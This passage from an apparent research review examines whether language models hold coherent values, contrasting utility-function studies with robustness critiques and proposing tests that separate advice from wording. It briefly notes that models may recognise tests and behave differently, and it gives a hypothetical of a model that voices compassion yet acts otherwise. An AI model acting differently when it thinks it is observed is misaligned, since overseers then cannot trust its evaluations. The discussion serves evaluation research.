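Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, defend the opposite view, that large models have coherent values. They wrote 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. They asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers. Then they tested whether the choices fit a utility function, which assigns every outcome a number so that the model prefers higher numbers to lower ones. Their version allows for some randomness. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

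P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution.

The choices of larger models fitted this formula better. In the largest models, preferences formed a cycle (*x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*) in fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples, compared with 25 per cent for random choices. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activity, and did so more accurately for larger models. They conclude that values emerge "in a meaningful sense" as models grow.

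In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell dispute this kind of conclusion. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions from international surveys. Reversing the answer options, or asking for the text of an option instead of its number, often changed the answers by more than the typical difference between countries. Differences between countries are fairly small, because a country's average smooths out the disagreements among its citizens, but the models' answers changed for reasons unrelated to the content of the questions.

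Khan and colleagues also retested one of the best-known findings of Mazeika and colleagues, that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. With four answer options and no neutral one, GPT-4o again favoured some countries. When they added a fifth option, "no preference", it chose that option for every pair of the 11 countries. They infer that the ranking came from the way the question was asked. But a model that had merely learned to say that human lives have equal value would probably also choose "no preference". Allowing neutral answers changes the result, as Mahajan and colleagues found with other values, but it doesn't show which answers are sincere.

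Both sides can be right about most of their data, because Mazeika and colleagues average over the order of the options while Khan and colleagues measure the effect of changing it. As an invented example, suppose that the denominator in the formula above is 1, and that listing an option first adds 0.5 to the difference in its favour and listing it second subtracts 0.5.

| Difference in utility | Chosen when listed first | Chosen when listed second |
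|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | Over 99.9% | 99.4% |
| 0.2 | 76% | 38% |

A list of 500 very different outcomes contains many pairs with large differences, so the model will look coherent. On close pairs, the order of the options determines its answer. This would also explain why Oh and Demberg found steady answers in easy cases and unsteady ones in dilemmas. Whether to dismiss a good employee after three warnings is a close call for many people. If it is close for the model too, the manager may get different advice depending on which option she mentions first, even if the model ranks outcomes well on average.

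Coherence is also easier to achieve than it sounds, because any rule that gives each outcome a single score produces choices without cycles, even one that scores shorter descriptions higher. The models' choices in Mazeika and colleagues' study are clearly not that arbitrary, but a consistent ranking of sentences by how desirable they sound would pass the same test. The result shows that large models rank outcomes consistently when asked, but it doesn't show whether they act on that ranking.

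Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review for psychologists, distinguishes two kinds of validity that such debates tend to conflate. One, from psychological testing, concerns what a score means. The other, from experimental research, concerns whether a change in the prompt caused a change in the outcome for the reason the researcher gives. Lin argues that studies of language models need both, because the same text often serves as the measurement and the experimental result. Any causal claim rests on noise if the measurement is unreliable. A confounded experiment can also produce what Lin calls "measurement phantoms", artefacts of the prompt that look like traits.

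How much evidence a researcher needs depends on the claim. Reporting that a model usually advises managers to keep employees who look after sick relatives requires only sampling the cases well and varying the prompts. Calling the model compassionate also requires evidence that it has some property corresponding to compassion and that changes in this property change the score. For Lin, the property could be a feeling or a computational counterpart that plays a similar role in the model's behaviour. The steering experiments of Yu and colleagues address the causal part of this requirement, but only for questionnaire answers.

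### The model, the persona or the whole set-up

A disposition could belong to at least three things: the trained model, whatever its instructions; the persona the model is playing; or the model together with its system prompt, reasoning mode and temperature.

Plunkett and colleagues' experiment is a problem for the first option. After training, GPT-4o chose flats in the role of Macbeth and refrigerators in the role of Thor, weighting the options' features differently for each character, and it could partly report those weights. There is therefore no single answer to what GPT-4o itself valued in those choices. Values such as compassion may depend less on the character, but Costa and colleagues found that personas could change models' authority scores by almost three points out of five.

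Even a job title can change a model's preferences. Khan and colleagues rewrote cover letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and had models choose between the two versions as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. The role significantly changed the models' preferences on three of the six cultural dimensions. The researchers consider the change of role trivial and think it should make no difference, but that is debatable, since a coach may reasonably look for different things from an employer.

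Shanahan and colleagues attribute the apparent values to the character, not to the underlying model. But they concede that the difference between taking an action and only pretending to starts to look moot once a chatbot can send emails. If a model playing a strict personnel officer sends a dismissal letter, the employee loses her job whether the value belongs to the character or the model.

The third candidate is the most useful for a company, because the model with its settings is what gives the advice. But if every change of wording counts as a different set-up, each set-up will be perfectly consistent and no test can fail. The company can avoid this by deciding in advance what will stay the same, such as the model version and the system prompt, and what will vary, such as how managers phrase their messages. The disposition has to hold across everything that varies. The company also has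 to test it again when the developer updates the model, because the new version may behave differently under the same name.

### Whether it governs what the model does

A stable statement about a model may have no influence on the model's advice. Test scores are weak evidence of such influence, partly because the tests are public. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has been online for years, and a model may have learned typical answers to its items. Lin cites studies in which models answered familiar questionnaires consistently but lost that consistency when the wording became less familiar. A model's neat profile could therefore reflect how people talk about the questionnaire.

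A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Salecha and colleagues found this for personality items, and rewording the items did not remove the effect. Dilemmas are probably harder to recognise as tests, but a model could still recognise one from its two neat options and lack of irrelevant details. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that their methods cannot detect such recognition. Some of the newest models almost never misbehaved in their tests, which could mean that these models are well behaved or that they recognised the tests.

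Many studies rely on an LLM judge to decide what the model did, and these judges have biases of their own. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that models used as judges tend to favour their own writing. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* reports an average correlation of 0.51 between ratings by people and by LLM judges, which is moderate but leaves plenty of room for disagreement. A judge biased towards warm prose could rate a kindly worded dismissal as more compassionate than a blunt reprieve.

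Judges' tastes don't explain all of the gap between statements and behaviour, because that study also used human raters. Its clearest result was that people agreed fairly well about which models were guarded, or cautious, but the models' own descriptions correlated at −0.14 with those ratings. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it as much more guarded. Models that described themselves as wordy did not reliably write more words either.

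Most of these comparisons rank models against one another, so they do not show whether each model follows its own priorities. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* tests whether a model that agrees more strongly with one statement than another also acts on it more often in matching scenarios. In general, models did not, and for some the trend was negative. According to the study, these negative trends mostly reflect the lack of any relationship and should not be read as a stable reversal.

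People's statements have also been poor predictors of their behaviour. In the early 1930s, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple at a time of widespread prejudice against Chinese people. As he reported in *Attitudes vs. Actions* (1934), they visited 251 hotels, restaurants and similar places, and only one turned them away. Months later he wrote to ask the owners whether they would accept Chinese guests. Of the 128 who replied, more than 90 per cent said no.

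The study has two obvious weaknesses, and both have parallels in research on models. The person who answered the letter may not have been the one at the desk, just as the persona that answers a questionnaire may not be the one that advises the manager. The letter was also about Chinese guests in general, while the couple were polite, well dressed and accompanied by a white professor. Similarly, "compassion" in general is a different subject from an employee who has been late eleven times.

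Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein turned the second point into a principle in *Attitude-Behavior Relations* (1977). They argued that an attitude predicts behaviour well when the two match in the action, its target, its context and its time. A general attitude matches no single act very closely, so it should predict a whole set of relevant acts better than any one of them. The arithmetic supports them. If an attitude correlates with each of *n* acts at *r*, and the acts correlate with one another at *c*, its correlation with their total is

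R = r × √n / √(1 + (n − 1) × c)

If *r* is 0.15 and *c* is 0.05, which are invented but plausible values, the attitude correlates at 0.15 with one act, 0.39 with the total of ten acts and 0.61 with the total of 100. A person's religious attitudes may hardly predict whether she prays on a given day, but they can predict fairly well how much she does for her religion over a year.

This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses a model's stated values because of one harsh answer. It is a weaker defence of the moral-foundation scores, because Jung and colleagues had already combined 37 to 60 dilemmas per foundation and still found no clear relationship, though they had too few models to rule out a moderate one. Asking more specific questions should help. A model's answer to "Should a manager keep a good employee who is late because she cares for a parent?" will probably predict its advice in the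 lateness case, but a manager who asks that has practically asked for the advice itself.

### When varying answers show judgement

Some philosophers would not expect a good adviser's answers to follow from a general value. Moral particularists, of whom Jonathan Dancy is the best known, hold that moral judgement does not depend on general principles. Dancy's main argument in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) is that the same fact can count in favour of an action in one case and against it in another. He illustrates this with an example about belief. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to think it is red. But for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red, it is a reason to think the thing is blue.

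An employee's duties as a carer can work the same way. In the lateness case, looking after her father is a reason not to penalise her. If she drove a school bus and her nights with him left her exhausted, it would be a reason to take her off the rota. A model could therefore relax the attendance rule in the office and enforce it at the bus depot without contradicting itself.

Not everyone accepts that the same fact can count in someone's favour in one case and against them in another. Followers of W. D. Ross would say that her hardship always counts in her favour but is outweighed by the children's safety. This disagreement matters little for testing a model, because both views allow the verdict to change only when the morally relevant facts change. Particularism therefore does not justify a model's reversing its preferences when the label "Case 1" is changed to "(A)".

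A more serious worry is that particularism could excuse any inconsistency. Two cases always differ in some detail, and a language model can give a plausible reason for treating them differently even if that reason didn't cause its answers to differ. The defence is convincing only if someone names the relevant detail before seeing the answers, and the answers then vary with that detail in new cases.

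Lin cites a result from other researchers that shows why the prediction has to come first. In simulations of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an authority orders the participant to give a learner electric shocks, models told to be highly agreeable disobeyed much earlier than models given no personality. This behaviour conflicts with the trait if agreeableness means compliance, but fits it if agreeableness means concern for others.

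### Tests for the lateness case

The manager's question can now be put as a choice between two explanations. On one, the model is disposed to give weight to an employee's hardship. On the other, it has a habit of wording, so that it writes compassionately about itself and perhaps about her, while something else settles the advice. The two explanations lead to different predictions:

| What the tester does | If the model gives weight to hardship | If it has a habit of wording |
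|---|---|---|
| Changes the order and labels of "keep" and "dismiss" | The advice stays much the same | The advice may follow the order or label |
| Makes the father's illness gradually less serious | Support for keeping her falls gradually | The sympathy remains, and the advice does not follow the illness |
| Asks for a reply of one word, or in a cold style | The advice survives without the sympathy | Taking away the sympathy leaves nothing consistent |
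| Connects the model to the personnel software | It changes her shifts or delays the letter, as it had advised | It writes kindly and sends the letter anyway |
| Uses other staff decisions, such as redundancies and sick leave | Hardship has some influence on most of them | Hardship affects the tone of all of them and the outcome of few |

In each test, the tester should record the decision, such as whether the employee keeps her job and on what hours, separately from the tone. A person or a simple rule can do this without relying on an LLM judge to assess compassion. Anonymised messages from real managers would be better than tidy vignettes, because the model is less likely to recognise them as a test.

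The facts and the emotional language usually arrive together, since people write about a dying father more movingly than about late nights out. A tester can separate them by writing each version of the case twice, once in the flat style of a personnel file and once emotionally. Here are two invented sets of results, showing the percentage of cases in which the model recommends keeping the employee:

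| Reason for lateness | Gives weight to hardship: flat | Gives weight to hardship: emotional | Habit of wording: flat | Habit of wording: emotional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick father | 70 | 74 | 36 | 68 |
| Late nights out | 30 | 34 | 32 | 64 |

In the first set, the reason for her lateness changes the advice by 40 points and the style by 4. In the second, it changes the advice by 4 points and the style by 32. With 200 separate cases in each cell, the margin of error on these differences is about 7 points, so the two patterns are easy to tell apart. Asking about a single case 200 times would only show how the model handles that case.

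Even the first pattern would not show that the model's statement about compassion was useful, because the manager could have learned everything from the test. To check the statement, she would need several models that differ in how much weight they give to hardship. She would ask each model, in a separate conversation, how much a sick relative should affect such decisions, and ask the same question about AI assistants in general. If a model's answer about itself predicts its advice no better than its answer about assistants in general, or than another model's answer, it gives her no information specific to that model.
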